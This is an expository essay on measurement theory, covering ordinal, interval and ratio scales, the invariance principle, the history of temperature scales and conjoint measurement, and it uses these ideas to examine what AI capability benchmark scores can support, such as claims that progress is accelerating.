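# Ordinal and interval scales in the measurement of AI systems

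## Scale types and the invariance principle

In measurement theory, an attribute is the property someone sets out to measure, and a scale's type describes how much information its numbers give about that attribute. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only order. Geologists give quartz a hardness of 7 and calcite a hardness of 3 because quartz scratches calcite, but the two numbers don't show how much harder quartz is. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, the sizes of the gaps between numbers are also meaningful. Stevens (1946) introduced both terms in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, with loudness and intelligence among his examples. People now routinely assign numbers to two attributes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, capability and safety.

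A test's scale type affects which claims about AI models its scores can support. Suppose a test gives three successive models, C, B and A, scores of 10, 20 and 40. If the test only puts the models in order, its designers could have reported 10, 39 and 40 instead without losing any information. Both sets of scores support the claim that A is more capable than B, as would any other set that kept the order. But the step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B only in the first set, so the test can't support the claim that the later step was larger, which people make when they argue that progress is speeding up.

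### From an ordering to numbers

Stevens, who ran a laboratory for the psychology of hearing at Harvard, was responding to a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked in 1932 whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940, mainly over addition. A person can add two weights by putting them in one pan of a balance, or two lengths by laying rods end to end, but nobody knew how to add one sensation of loudness to another. The physicist Norman Campbell, a member, held that measurement from first principles requires an operation of that kind. According to Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, a majority of the committee declared such measurement impossible in psychology.

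Stevens thought addition was the wrong test of measurement. He defined measurement as any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and he classified the rules by how much the numerals could change while the scale still served all its purposes.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, gave this idea an exact form. They start from a set of objects and the relations that people observe among them. For AI the objects might be models, with ≽ as the symbol for "is at least as capable as". A representation is an assignment of numbers to objects that mirrors the observed relations. Here that means a function f, giving each model a number, such that

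a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

Such a function exists only if the relation meets two conditions, which Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat as the basis of all measurement of this kind. The relation must be transitive: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c. It must also be connected, meaning that for any two models, at least one is at least as capable as the other. For a finite set of models, these conditions are also sufficient, because we can reproduce the order by assigning each model the number of models in the set that it is at least as capable as, including itself.

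Capability comparisons between AI models need not meet either condition. Suppose three models rank A, B, C from best to worst on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. If "more capable" means "better on most of the tasks", then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so transitivity fails. A representation would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which no numbers satisfy. If "at least as capable" means "at least as good on every task", no two of the three models stand in the relation, so connectedness fails. Even the claim that A is more capable than B, when expressed as a pair of numbers on a single scale, therefore assumes that both conditions hold, which a researcher could check and find false.

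The uniqueness of a representation, when one exists, depends on how many other assignments would work equally well. If the numbers only have to reproduce an order, any strictly increasing function of them will also work. Richer observations leave less freedom. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier and also when two objects together balance a third, so the numbers for weight must satisfy f(a and b together) = f(a) + f(b) as well as give the right order. Squaring them no longer works, because 1 + 2 = 3 but 1 + 4 is not 9. Multiplying them all by a positive constant does work, as in converting pounds to grams. An ordinary thermometer leaves a little more freedom than the balance, because both the unit and the zero can be chosen.

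A transformation of a scale's numbers is admissible if it keeps all the empirical information they carry. The class of admissible transformations defines the scale's type. Stevens distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes also recognise the absolute scale, which allows no change to its numbers.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | A statement that survives them |
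|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | These two models have the same architecture. |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Quartz is harder than calcite. |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a positive | Tuesday's rise in temperature was twice Monday's. |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a positive | This sample weighs 1.4 times as much as that one. |
| Absolute | x → x only | There are seven people in the room. |

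Each class of transformations contains the class in the row beneath it. If every strictly increasing function leaves a statement's truth unchanged, then every change of unit and zero does too. Any statement allowed on an ordinal scale is therefore also allowed on an interval scale. The classification is not entirely settled. Stevens treated counting as a ratio scale, while Suppes and Zinnes call it absolute. Suppes and Zinnes also allow strictly decreasing functions on an ordinal scale, because they consider it only a convention that harder minerals get higher numbers. The usual definition follows that convention and allows only strictly increasing functions.

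### Which statements survive

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales it uses. In this technical sense, "Calcite is harder than quartz" is meaningful, although it is false. "The gap in hardness between quartz and calcite is twice the gap between calcite and gypsum" is not meaningful, because it is true under some equally good numberings of the minerals and false under others. The invariance principle is the resulting rule that a number carries only the information preserved by every admissible transformation of its scale. According to Narens and Mausfeld (1992), physicists had long excluded relations that change with the choice of scale, a practice that grew into dimensional analysis, and Stevens brought similar ideas into psychology.

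The principle separates interval scales from ordinal ones by what happens to gaps. Let x, y, z and w be four numbers on an interval scale, and rewrite each as x′ = ax + b, and so on. Then

x′ − y′ = (ax + b) − (ay + b) = a(x − y), and likewise z′ − w′ = a(z − w), so

(x′ − y′) / (z′ − w′) = (x − y) / (z − w).

Replacing x with ax + b, where a > 0, leaves ratios of differences unchanged, because the zero b cancels in the subtraction and the unit a cancels in the division. The converse also holds. Suppose a strictly increasing function g, defined on all the real numbers, leaves every ratio of differences unchanged. Comparing the difference between x and 0 with the difference between 1 and 0 gives (g(x) − g(0)) / (g(1) − g(0)) = x, and so g(x) = (g(1) − g(0))x + g(0), which has the form ax + b. A scale is therefore an interval scale exactly when ratios of differences are meaningful and nothing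 more is.

For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The gaps of 10 and 20 degrees become 18 and 36, so the upper gap is still twice the lower one. But the ratio of the first two temperatures changes from 2 in Celsius to 1.36 in Fahrenheit. Temperature has a ratio scale when measured from absolute zero, and on that scale 20 °C is less than 4 per cent higher than 10 °C.

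Suppose a test only ranks three AI models, and we code them as 10, 20 and 40. Replacing each code x with log x or −1/x is admissible, because both functions are strictly increasing for positive x and so preserve the order.

| Rewriting | Values | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10, 20, 40 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Celsius to Fahrenheit | 50, 68, 104 | 18 | 36 | 2 |
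| Logarithm (base 10) | 1, 1.30, 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| −1/x | −0.1, −0.05, −0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The choice of numbering determines whether progress accelerates, holds steady or slows down, and the ranking of the three models gives no reason to prefer one numbering to another. Anyone who thinks the original numbers are right has to appeal to a further fact about the models or the test.

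One way around the principle is to name the scale. "Model A scored 20 points more than model B on this test, and B scored 10 points more than C" is either true or false, and rescaling the scores doesn't change which. Suppes and Zinnes consider the same move for temperature, using a day with a maximum of 110 °F that follows a day with a maximum of 100 °F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit and 1.15 in Celsius. A report that specifies Fahrenheit is definite, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Similarly, a points difference on a named test is a fact about the scores. To conclude that A and B differ more in capability than B and C do, one needs to know the scale type.

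One has to apply the invariance principle to whole statements. Suppes and Zinnes show that the same operation can be acceptable in one statement and make another meaningless. On an interval scale, it makes sense to say that the mean maximum temperature in January exceeded the mean maximum in February, even though computing a mean involves adding temperatures, because moving the zero changes both means by the same amount. It makes no sense to say that the maxima of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the first two add up to more than the third, but they no longer do if moving the zero turns the readings into 0, 1 and 1. Whether a scale's type should restrict which statistics a researcher computes is a separate dispute.

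A statement that passes the invariance test may still not be meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness, since statements in classical mechanics arguably must also keep their truth value in a uniformly moving frame of reference. Two decades later, Narens and Luce thought it still unclear when invariance is an adequate criterion. These doubts concern statements that pass the test, so they do not support a claim about steps whose truth changes from one admissible numbering to another.

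### How much a comparison of steps requires

The claim that one step was larger than another needs less than an interval scale. An ordering of the gaps is enough, because the claim doesn't depend on the ratio between them. Suppes and Zinnes describe experiments in which a listener judges whether the difference in pitch between two sounds is no greater than the difference between two others. They call a scale hyperordinal if its admissible transformations preserve the order of gaps as well as the order of objects. Their example turns the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 1, 2, 5 and 15. This keeps all the gaps between numbers in the same order but changes the ratio of the second step to the first from 2 to 3.

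How far this falls short of an interval scale depends on the number of objects. If three objects are at 1, 1.5 and 3, and we know only their order and that the upper gap is larger, then with the lower two fixed, the top object could have any number above 2. With 20 or more objects, and no gap far out of proportion to the others, Suppes and Zinnes expect comparisons of gaps to restrict the numbers almost as much as an interval scale does. If the objects fill a continuum, the scale is an interval scale, because any transformation that preserves order and keeps equal gaps equal must have the form ax + b.

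Claiming that the step from B to A was the larger one therefore requires less than a full interval scale for capability, but it still requires evidence about the sizes of the gaps. A test that only ranks the models doesn't provide that evidence.

### Why there are so few scale types

Stevens offered no argument for his list. Infinitely many classes of transformations could mathematically serve as scale types, yet scientists keep arriving at the same few. Narens and Luce report a theorem that explains much of this.

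The theorem is about symmetries, which here means rearrangements of the objects that preserve every observed relation. For example, replacing every rod with one twice as long is a symmetry, because longer rods are still longer and two rods that together matched a third still match it. Two numbers help classify the symmetries of an attribute. The first is how many objects can be sent to freely chosen destinations, provided their order is preserved. The second is how many objects' destinations must be known to determine the whole rearrangement.

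On a ratio scale, multiplying by a suitable constant can change any given length to any other, and the new value of a single rod is enough to determine the constant. An interval scale allows transformations of the form ax + b, where a is positive. Because there are two constants, a transformation can give any two objects with different values any new values in the same order, and those two new values determine all the others. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that preserves order, so any finite number of objects can be given any new values in the same order, and knowing the new values of a hundred objects doesn't determine the rest.

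The theorem needs three conditions. The values of the attribute must fill the real number line or its positive half. For any two objects, there must be a symmetry that carries one to the other. And knowing where a symmetry sends some finite number of objects must be enough to determine it completely. Under these conditions, only three types are possible: the ratio scale, the interval scale and a rarely seen type in between, on which the zero moves freely but the unit can change only by whole-number powers of some fixed factor. Narens proved that there is no scale on which the destinations of three objects, or any larger finite number, can be chosen freely and also determine the whole symmetry. Alper supplied the proof for the type in between.

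The theorem's conditions exclude many cases. Ordinal scales fail the last condition, so the theorem does not show that they are rare or suspect. Probability fails the requirement that no object be special, because a certain event is at least as likely as every other event, an uncertain one is not, and no symmetry can exchange the two. An attribute with a highest or lowest value fails in the same way, and Narens and Luce remark that many psychological attributes appear to be bounded. A finite list of AI models also fails. Thirty models in strict order have only one symmetry, which leaves every model in place, so the theorem could apply to capability only if capability is treated as an idealised continuum.

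Even if capability has more structure than a bare order, the theorem does not establish that it has at least an interval scale. The theorem allows almost nothing between an order and an interval scale only when certain symmetries hold, and those symmetries would have to be shown for capability. Narens and Luce say that the symmetry characteristic of interval scales, the freedom to send any two objects to any two destinations in the same order, has proved very hard to translate into conditions that an experimenter could check.

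### What fixes the type of a scale

The numerals 10, 20 and 40 could be temperatures, ranks, weights or the numbers on football shirts, so we can't tell from the numerals alone which transformations are admissible. Suppes and Zinnes therefore define a scale as three things together: the objects with their observed relations, the numbers with the numerical relations chosen to mirror them, and the function that links the two. They point out that one cannot determine the scale type from the function alone.

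The scale type also depends on how one chooses to represent the observed relations. Suppose that, for weight, we represent putting two objects in the same pan by multiplication instead of addition, and replace each number m by e^m. Since e^(m + n) = e^m × e^n, the new numbers fit every result from the balance as well as the old ones did. But the admissible rewriting is now raising to a positive power, x → x^k, instead of multiplying by a constant, even though the objects and the balance are the same.

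Convention can hide a scale's type, as Narens and Luce illustrate with density. If containers of different volumes are filled with different substances and ordered by mass, the ordering fixes numbers for the substances only up to a multiplier and an exponent. Physicists choose the exponent that makes density equal to mass divided by volume, so density looks like an ordinary ratio scale. But the ordering alone doesn't make it one; that takes further physical structure.

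Stevens classed his own scale of loudness as a ratio scale because of an experiment in which listeners judged the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. He later assumed that his method of magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers directly to what they sense, also produced ratio scales. Narens and Luce find this assumption extremely difficult to defend. People who are asked for ratios will give them, but their answers may not be consistent with one another in the way ratios must be. For example, if a listener judges one tone twice as loud as a second, and the second three times as loud as a third, consistency requires the listener to judge the first six times as loud as the third.

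Stevens also believed that an interval scale requires an operation for determining when two intervals are equal. Suppes and Zinnes drop this requirement. For them, a scale is an interval scale if every assignment of numbers that fits the observations can be converted into every other by changing the unit and zero, even if no one has directly compared two intervals. This allows more ways of establishing equal intervals, as physicists eventually did for temperature, but the observations must still rule out assignments that differ in any other way.

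The same number can belong to different types of scale, depending on which attribute it is supposed to measure. The number of parameters in a language model (the values set during training) is a count, so it cannot be transformed into other numbers and remain a count. As a measure of capability, the same number would at best rank models, and the ranking would be wrong whenever a small model outperformed a large one. A precise reading from a well-defined procedure therefore does not guarantee that the number measures the intended attribute. A kitchen balance can be trusted because somebody has checked the movement of its spring against known weights, but Suppes and Zinnes complain that behavioural scientists too often use instruments whose direct readings nobody has shown to correspond to any established scale.

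The invariance principle is easily confused with "measurement invariance", a concept from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with tests. A test has measurement invariance when it works the same way for different groups of people, so that two test-takers with the same level of the trait can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. This concerns what happens when the population changes and the scoring stays fixed, whereas the invariance principle concerns what happens when different numbers are assigned to the same objects. A mathematics test could treat speakers of two languages fairly and still only rank the test-takers, and a scale with equal intervals within one group might be biased against another.

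### Scale types for AI

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to use this vocabulary. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites Stevens and proposes to define scales by reference points that people know, as freezing and boiling water anchor a thermometer. It then proposes to define which operations the scale should support: differences for an interval scale, ratios for a ratio scale. Two reference points fix the zero and the unit, but a thermometer with both marks in the right place can still have unevenly spaced degrees between them.

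*Position* (2025) proposes that evaluators fill in an "Evaluation Card", starting with what a higher score means. One evaluator may report a plain average over the questions, while another reports a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from the pattern of right and wrong answers. These scores are not directly comparable, even if both are labelled "capability".

Perrier (2025) applies the scheme most fully in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, giving an AI example for each of Stevens's types. Classifying models by architecture is nominal. A leaderboard is ordinal because it shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Training time, energy consumption and parameter count are measured on ratio scales. For the interval scale, Perrier offers a capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models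 that estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The ratio scales all measure a model's size or the resources that go into it, and Perrier describes the one interval scale for what a model can do as "hypothetical".

Perrier mainly argues for a general theory of measurement for AI, with different methods for different layers of a system, from the hardware up to its dealings with people and other systems. Perrier's few tentative examples of what the theory might contain include a disclosure rule, which would require anyone who puts forward a measurement of an AI system to declare four things: the objects or events it concerns, the numerical structure used to represent them, the function that maps them to that structure, and the set of transformations that leave the empirical content of the numbers unchanged. For the test with scores of 10, 20 and 40, the declared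 transformations would settle the dispute about steps. If the designers wrote "any strictly increasing function", no reader could take the scores as evidence that the larger step came last. Readers could do so if the designers wrote "ax + b, with a positive", and could also ask what observations had ruled out replacing the scores with their logarithms.

Perrier's paper outlines a research programme but does not establish a scale type for any measure of capability. It lists reasons to expect difficulty. A system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, in which case it might be impossible to order systems on a single scale from less to more capable, and a partial order or several separate scales would be needed. Systems also change with further training, and a measure that holds steady in one domain may lose its validity in another. Perrier calls establishing the appropriate scale type for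 each attribute of an AI system "a major theoretical challenge".

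## Temperature: how an ordering gained equal intervals

Temperature began as an ordering of things by how hot they felt, and it now has a ratio scale. Nobody can directly compare two rises in temperature to see whether they are equal, so physicists had to establish equal intervals indirectly. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs how they did it in *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its tables and arguments.

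People can usually tell by touch which of two bodies is hotter, but touch does not give one consistent order. The same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand just out of ice water and cool to a hand just out of hot water. The thermoscope, which Machin, in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, dates to the late 1500s, instead uses air or liquid that expands as it warms. If the volume always rises with temperature, a higher column means a hotter body. Water does not meet this condition, because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C. With a reliable thermoscope, an observer could claim that noon today was hotter than noon a month ago, although nobody could feel both at once. Observers still could not compare readings from two thermoscopes of different sizes.

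Fixed points let observers in different cities agree on a zero and a unit. According to *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales*, Carlo Rinaldini first suggested using melting ice and boiling water in 1694. An instrument maker marks the height of the column at each point and divides the space between the marks into equal parts. A thermoscope is enough to check that a point is fixed, since the column only has to return to the same height. Boiling water was less reliable because it can heat well past its usual boiling point before it boils. It remained usable, according to Chang's explanation in NYU's notes, because ordinary water in slightly dirty vessels rarely overheats, and because Henry Cavendish found that steam gave a steadier mark than the water itself. However, the divisions on the glass marked equal lengths of liquid, not necessarily equal differences in temperature.

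### Fluids that disagree between the fixed points

Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrate them at those points. Between them, the readings differ, as a table from Chang's book shows. Each row gives the readings of three thermometers at the same temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
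| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all put the five temperatures in the same order. But the second and third steps are equal on the mercury thermometer (25 and 25), while the third is larger on the alcohol one (22 and 26) and much larger on the water one (21 and 31). Two fixed points and a correct order were therefore not enough to show that two rises in temperature were equal.

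To infer temperature from the volume of a liquid, one needs the law that connects the two, but testing that law requires already knowing the temperatures, which only a thermometer can supply. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circle in 1772 by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should settle at a temperature halfway between them. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the halfway point was 40. At that point the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that mercury was the natural liquid to use. His argument assumes that a given amount of water needs the same heat for every degree. Theorists who took heat to be a substance called caloric disputed this. René-Just Haüy argued in 1803 that the mixture must be cooler than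 De Luc calculated. John Dalton argued in 1808 that it must be hotter, because mixing hot and cold water reduces the total volume and with it the capacity to hold caloric. Measuring water's heat capacity at different temperatures could have settled the matter, but that required a thermometer with equal degrees.

Gases looked more promising because Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction of their initial volume for the same rise in temperature. But all gases could still expand faster at high temperatures than at low ones, so this agreement didn't show that equal expansions mark equal intervals of temperature. Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to show this in 1821 with a derivation from the caloric theory, but the derivation depended on assumptions about particles of caloric.

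### Regnault's comparisons

In results published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault set the theories aside and tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability. Mercury thermometers did not agree. According to NYU's notes, when the air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

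According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), Regnault showed that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than competing thermometers, but he did not prove it correct. He gave laboratories a numerical standard they could reproduce, so a physicist could report a gap of 20 degrees on the air thermometer and expect others to find the same gap. It remained an open question whether 20 degrees near freezing represented the same difference in temperature as 20 degrees near 300 °C.

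A year afterwards, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put it more strongly in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*. Because the air thermometer depends on a particular substance, he considered its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though useful in practice.

### Thomson's two definitions

Thomson found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine does work as heat passes through it from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. In 1848 Thomson proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat passing through a perfect engine would produce the same amount of work for every degree it fell. He calculated that a unit of heat produced less work over a degree of the air thermometer at high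 temperatures than at low ones. With the two scales set to agree at 0 and 100, a reading of 20 on the air thermometer became about 22 on his scale, and 200 became about 180.

He then changed the definition. James Joule persuaded him that an engine converts some of its heat into work, whereas Carnot had supposed that all of it passes through. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

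T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

The two definitions make different intervals equal. An engine working between temperatures T₁ and T₂ on the 1854 scale turns the fraction 1 − Q₂/Q₁ = 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work. The 1848 definition requires this fraction to be the same for every one-degree step, so each step down must divide the 1854 temperature by the same factor. The 1848 temperature is therefore the logarithm of the 1854 temperature, apart from the choice of zero and unit. For bodies at 100, 200 and 400 on the 1854 scale, whose unit is now called the kelvin, the upper gap is twice the lower one, but the two gaps are equal on the 1848 scale. Both scales can be defined using the same engines, without reference to any particular fluid.

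Physicists kept the 1854 definition, which Thomson had introduced as a "more convenient assumption". It was convenient partly because it nearly matched the air thermometer. Joule and Thomson measured how much real gases cool when they pass through a narrow opening, which an ideal gas would not do, and used the results to calculate corrections to the air thermometer. According to NYU's notes, the corrections were at most about 0.04 degrees between freezing and boiling, and about 0.4 at 300 °C. Physicists could now claim that two rises in temperature were equal, or that one body was 1.5 times as hot as another, without referring to a particular fluid. The 2019 redefinition of the kelvin changed only how they fix the unit, which is the one choice a ratio scale leaves open.

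### Whether the agreement is only a convention

Someone could object that physicists simply agreed on a scale and then treated their agreement as evidence for it. Some of Chang's history supports this objection. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics used other methods to correct his measurements. Chang thinks each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. NYU's notes quote him as writing that their main strength was "their agreement with each other". Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, the type he had discredited. His test also assumes that a body has only one temperature at a time, a principle that Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify.

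Chang replies that agreement is evidence when the results could have disagreed. If physicists determine the same quantity several times under one set of assumptions, agreement between the results supports the assumptions and disagreement counts against them, as it did for mercury thermometers. De Luc's test relied on an assumption about the heat capacity of water, but Regnault's needed almost no theory of heat, so its result was better evidence about the instruments. The mercury thermometer inside Regnault's apparatus did little to undermine the test, because he used it only to correct for a small amount of air in thin tubes, and because the test compared the final readings regardless of how he had reached them. Chang concedes that such a test might have been inconclusive, since several types of thermometer might have passed and still differed from one another, or none might have passed.

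Chang makes a larger concession about Thomson's scale, arguing that absolute temperature had no true values until physicists produced them by developing the scale. Joule and Thomson calculated their corrections to the air thermometer from its own uncorrected readings. Later physicists, beginning with Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier in 1887, treated this as the first round of a repeated procedure in which they corrected the thermometer, used it to recalculate the corrections, and then corrected it again. But the corrections still have to shrink, and thermometers filled with different gases have to converge on the same scale, and physicists could not make either happen by agreement.

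It was a matter of convention whether to call the 1854 numbers or their logarithms "temperature", and therefore which intervals count as equal. But it was an empirical question whether perfect engines running on different substances would give the same numbers. Given that they would, choosing a definition left only the zero and unit to choose on the 1848 scale, and only the unit on the 1854 scale.

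### Joining, mixing and comparing gaps

Sherry, in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011), credits the chemist Joseph Black with the decisive step from ordinal to quantitative temperature around 1760, almost 90 years before Thomson. Sherry also considers this history a better guide to the quantitative status of mental attributes than the models of measurement theory. However, those models can specify in advance which patterns of observation would establish equal intervals, which the history cannot do.

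The oldest way to get equal intervals from an ordering is concatenation, which means joining two objects to make a third that also has the attribute. Otto Hölder published the standard conditions in 1901, and Narens and Luce illustrate them with rods laid end to end. The rods must have a consistent order by length. Replacing a rod in a row with a longer one must not make the row shorter, joining two rods must give something longer than either, and three rods must give the same total length however they are grouped. Whenever one rod is longer than another, some third rod must be short enough to fit in the gap. Enough copies of any rod must together be longer than any other rod (the Archimedean condition). Measuring a long rod by counting copies of a short one then gives a ratio scale. If seven copies fall short of the long rod and eight extend beyond it, it is between seven and eight times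 as long as the short one, and a shorter unit narrows the range.

Temperature offers no such operation, since two buckets of water at 40 °C do not make one at 80 °C. Mixing water at two different temperatures gives a temperature in between. Johann Pfanzagl showed in 1959 that an averaging operation like this can also produce an interval scale, given a condition that one can check without numbers. Combining the mixture of x and y with the mixture of u and v must give the same result as combining the mixture of x and u with the mixture of y and v. Mixing equal weights of water satisfies this condition because the mixture's heat content per gram is the average of the two. De Luc's method therefore establishes an interval scale for the heat content of water. It is an interval scale for temperature only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which Dalton and Haüy disputed.

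A second route starts from an ordering of gaps, such as listeners' judgements of differences in pitch. Gaps that share an endpoint can be joined like rods laid end to end. If the gap from a to b is at least the gap from a′ to b′, and the gap from b to c is at least the gap from b′ to c′, then the gap from a to c must be at least the gap from a′ to c′. With enough objects, one can build a sequence of equal steps and count them. Thomson's 1848 scale has this form, and the larger of two temperature gaps is the one across which a unit of heat can do more work.

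### Conjoint measurement

The third route is the theory of conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It establishes interval scales for two attributes from the order of their joint effects alone, without joining objects or judging gaps. Narens and Luce give the example of an animal choosing among amounts of food that arrive after different delays. The choices order the combinations of amount and delay, and the theory can be used to test whether that order could come from adding a number for the amount to a number for the delay. Luce (1965) applies the theory to moving bodies ordered by kinetic energy. Energy is proportional to mass times the square of velocity, so its logarithm is a sum of one term for mass and one for velocity. Psychometricians have applied the same idea to tests, with test-takers and questions as the two factors.

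Let (a, x) be the joint effect of level a of the first attribute and level x of the second. An additive representation assigns numbers f(a) and g(x) to the levels so that one combination ranks at least as high as another exactly when its sum f(a) + g(x) is at least as large. The levels of each attribute must then have the same order whichever level of the other attribute they are combined with. This condition, called independence or single cancellation, gives only an order on each attribute.

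Double cancellation demands more. It requires that

if (a₁, x₂) ≽ (a₂, x₁) and (a₂, x₃) ≽ (a₃, x₂), then (a₁, x₃) ≽ (a₃, x₁).

Any additive representation satisfies it. The two premises become

f(a₁) + g(x₂) ≥ f(a₂) + g(x₁) and f(a₂) + g(x₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(x₂).

Adding the two inequalities puts f(a₂) and g(x₂) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a₁) + g(x₃) ≥ f(a₃) + g(x₁), which is the conclusion.

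In the next two tables, the numbers are ranks from 1 for the smallest joint effect to 9 for the largest.

| Passes | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| a₂ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| a₃ | 4 | 7 | 9 |

| Fails | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a₂ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| a₃ | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Every row and column increases in both tables, so both satisfy single cancellation. Both also satisfy the premises of double cancellation, because 3 exceeds 2 and 8 exceeds 7. In the first table (a₁, x₃) ranks 5 and (a₃, x₁) ranks 4, as the conclusion requires. In the second table those two ranks are swapped, so the condition fails. The second table is therefore not additive, and no choice of f and g can reproduce it. Because the condition depends only on the order of the nine entries, testing it requires no interval measurements, and no strictly increasing transformation of the entries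 would change the result.

Passing the test is necessary for an additive representation, but it does not make the numbers unique. The uniqueness theorem also requires two other conditions. Solvability requires that the levels of each attribute be fine enough to match effects exactly. In its weaker form, it requires that if one level of a gives too large an effect when paired with a certain x, and another gives too small an effect, some level in between gives exactly the right one. Solvability lets a researcher build equal steps. The researcher starts with a₁ and two levels x₁ and x₂, finds the a₂ for which (a₂, x₁) matches (a₁, x₂), then the a₃ for which (a₃, x₁) matches (a₂, x₂), and so on. Each step along the a's compensates for the same change from x₂ to x₁, so the steps are equal. The Archimedean condition requires that such a sequence eventually pass any level. Psychologists built such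 sequences for loudness in the early 1970s.

When all the conditions hold, an additive representation is unique up to a positive linear transformation (Luce and Narens, 1983). Each attribute has its own zero, and the two share a unit. Both therefore have interval scales, even though every observation recorded only order.

### Why a few objects leave the numbers loose

A finite table usually falls short of this. The table that passes has at least these two additive representations:

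| | a₁, a₂, a₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | First a-step ÷ second a-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0, 4, 6 | 0, 5, 8 | 2 |
| Second fit | 0, 10, 12 | 0, 11, 15 | 5 |

Both sets of numbers give sums in exactly the order of the table, but no change of zero and unit turns 0, 4, 6 into 0, 10, 12. This is possible because a strict inequality between two sums still holds if we change the numbers slightly, and the same is true of any finite list of strict inequalities. Only an exact tie removes this freedom, because it gives an equation. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* relates uniqueness on finite sets to whether the observed ties give enough independent equations. With three levels of each of the two attributes, there are six numbers to find. Choosing the two zeros and the common unit fixes three of them, so uniqueness requires three independent ties. Noisy observations seldom produce any exact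 ties.

The table still gives some information about the gaps. It ranks (a₂, x₂) above (a₁, x₃), and (a₂, x₃) above (a₃, x₂). In any additive representation, adding those two inequalities and cancelling gives 2f(a₂) > f(a₁) + f(a₃), so the step from a₁ to a₂ is larger than the step from a₂ to a₃. The ratio of the first step to the second could be any number above 1.

### Scales in between

The psychologist Clyde Coombs described scales of this kind in 1950 and called them ordered metric scales. Unlike the hyperordinal scales of Suppes and Zinnes, they need not order every gap between objects. Coombs compared gaps using people's preferences. Suppose four political candidates stand at positions A, B, C and D from left to right, and every voter prefers the nearer of any two candidates. A voter who prefers C to B is to the right of the midpoint between B and C. If the same voter prefers A to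 D, the voter is also to the left of the midpoint between A and D. So (B + C)/2 < (A + D)/2, which rearranges to B − A < D − C. These preferences show that C and D are further apart than A and B, but not how large the gap between B and C is.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that many working scales lie between ordinal and interval because researchers know something about the intervals without knowing that they are equal. Suppose they know that no interval between neighbouring grades is three or more times as large as any other. A rise of three grades must then be larger than a rise of one, but a rise of two might not be. Researchers who treated the scale as ordinal could not conclude that either rise was larger than a rise of one, while those who treated it as interval would conclude that both were.

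Larroulet Philippi asks what a researcher would have to believe for a scale to be merely ordinal. Let K be how reliably a difference in average scores indicates a real difference between two groups, with K = 1 when the intervals are equal and K near 0 when they vary wildly. Under the usual rule, researchers may not infer anything from average scores on an ordinal scale. In a standard Bayesian model, where beliefs are precise probabilities, only a researcher who is certain that K is near 0 would follow that rule. But that certainty is a strong opinion about the intervals, and an ordinal scale is supposed to involve no information about them. Larroulet Philippi acknowledges in a footnote that a researcher with imprecise probabilities could represent complete ignorance, but replies that complete ignorance is also rare.

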